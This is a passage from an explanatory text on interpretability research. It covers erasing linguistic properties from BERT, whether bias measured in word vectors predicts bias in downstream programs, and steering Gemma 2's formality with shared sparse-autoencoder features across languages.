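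Mean projection removes only one direction per label, the average vector for that label minus the average for all the others, much like a semantic axis. Removing 41 random directions barely affected BERT, while removing the 41 for grammatical relations lowered its accuracy by about 15 points. A second method, LEACE, provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. It also lowered accuracy more than its random control did for all three properties. The 2025 results therefore confirm that BERT uses this information, but the effects are much smaller than in the original results.

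LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, and the four-layer probes on political vectors show why this limit matters. None of the six properties is social or pragmatic, so the results establish a general point about probes but do not show whether BERT uses politeness or a speaker's identity.

### From biased vectors to biased applications

For gender, researchers have tested whether changing the vectors changes how a program built on them behaves. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) noted in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that most work on removing bias from vectors assumed this link without checking it. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors, then made them more or less biased by deleting some of the stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or by moving words such as "she" and "housekeeper" apart or together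 after training. They did not remove a gender direction because that method was known to leave words in the same clusters.

They used each set of vectors to train a program for one of two tasks. The first was working out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and a biased program does worse when "he" becomes "she". The second was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a biased program does better for some targets than for others. Across hundreds of trained programs, WEAT scores were moderately correlated with the programs' bias in a few set-ups, but uncorrelated or negatively correlated with it in most.

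The two measurements often concerned different stereotypes. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that one of the association tests compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun sentences are about occupations. They repeated the study with word lists taken from the data for each task, such as the occupations in the pronoun sentences. For hate speech, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to find words typical of hateful tweets and of tweets about men or women. They added a comparison between tweets that resembled African American English and tweets that resembled white speakers' English.

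When the lists matched, bias in the vectors had a moderate to high correlation with some measures of application bias and little or none with others. The 2020 conclusion was therefore too broad, but its advice to test the application itself still holds. A weak link is also to be expected in many cases, because even if the vectors stay fixed, the program learns from its own training data how much weight to give each direction in them. If it gives almost no weight to gender, a strong gender association in the vectors has little effect. If its training data are biased, it can behave unfairly even with nearly neutral vectors.

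### Making a language model more or less formal

Researchers have studied formality, a pragmatic quality, by changing a large language model's internal vectors and observing what it writes. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for a representation of informal language shared across languages in a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 131,072 features. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to from the texts that activate it.

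They collected 8,621 sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian containing words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" in "a big fire in London" and "That movie was straight fire". For each feature i they calculated how much more often it was active on the slang uses:

Δᵢ = P(active | slang) − P(active | literal)

They then took the 100 highest-scoring features in each language. Ten features were on all three lists in one of the model's deeper layers, and nine in an earlier layer. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the highest was 7. Most of the listed features belonged to only one language, so the overlap is small, but it is too large to be explained by chance.

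To test whether these features affect what Gemma writes, they averaged the directions of the ten deeper features into a vector v and added a multiple of it to the hidden state at every word the model generated:

h′ = h + αv

Positive values of α should make the text less formal and negative values more formal. The model completed 20 openings, such as "I think that...", in nine languages, and another language model rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. In every language, formality fell as α rose, with correlations from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese. Six of the nine languages, including Georgian and Japanese, were not used to choose the features. Across those six, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Random features did not produce the same shifts, and the text stayed fluent over this range of α.

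The automatic ratings are only moderately reliable. The researchers checked them against human ratings in four languages and found a correlation of 0.62, but they did not check the other five, which include Georgian and Japanese. About 10 per cent of the completions switched language, mostly to English, and Kialy and colleagues accept that the shared features may be partly anchored in English. But for the opening "In my opinion, the movie was...", the model produced informal expressions native to Russian and Hebrew rather than simply translating English slang.

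It is harder to say what the features represent. The two senses of "fire" differ in formality, but they also differ in meaning, since one expresses praise and the other refers to a disaster. A feature that responds to enthusiasm could therefore score highly on such sentences, and adding enthusiasm to a text would probably make it sound more casual. Kialy and colleagues think formality can't be completely separated from meaning, because people express formality partly through what they choose to say. Pairs such as "going" and "goin" would at least keep the meaning constant, but nobody has yet tested whether the same features respond to them.

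Gemma uses one table of static vectors both to look up the words it receives and to score the words it might produce next. When the researchers compared each shared feature with the entries in this table, about half of the features matched most strongly with informal or otherwise marked words, including "dudes", "vibes", "swag" and "dope". Entries that score highly on the same feature have something in common, so the static vectors probably carry some information about informality even without context.

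Adding the features makes Gemma's writing more casual, but that doesn't establish that Gemma normally relies on them. When the researchers steered it the other way, towards formality, it continued the opening "Yo, that party was..." in a plain, polite tone. This is some evidence that Gemma does rely on the features, but steering can do much more than cancel their contribution. A better test would set only these features to zero and check whether Gemma still matches the tone of a casual message.
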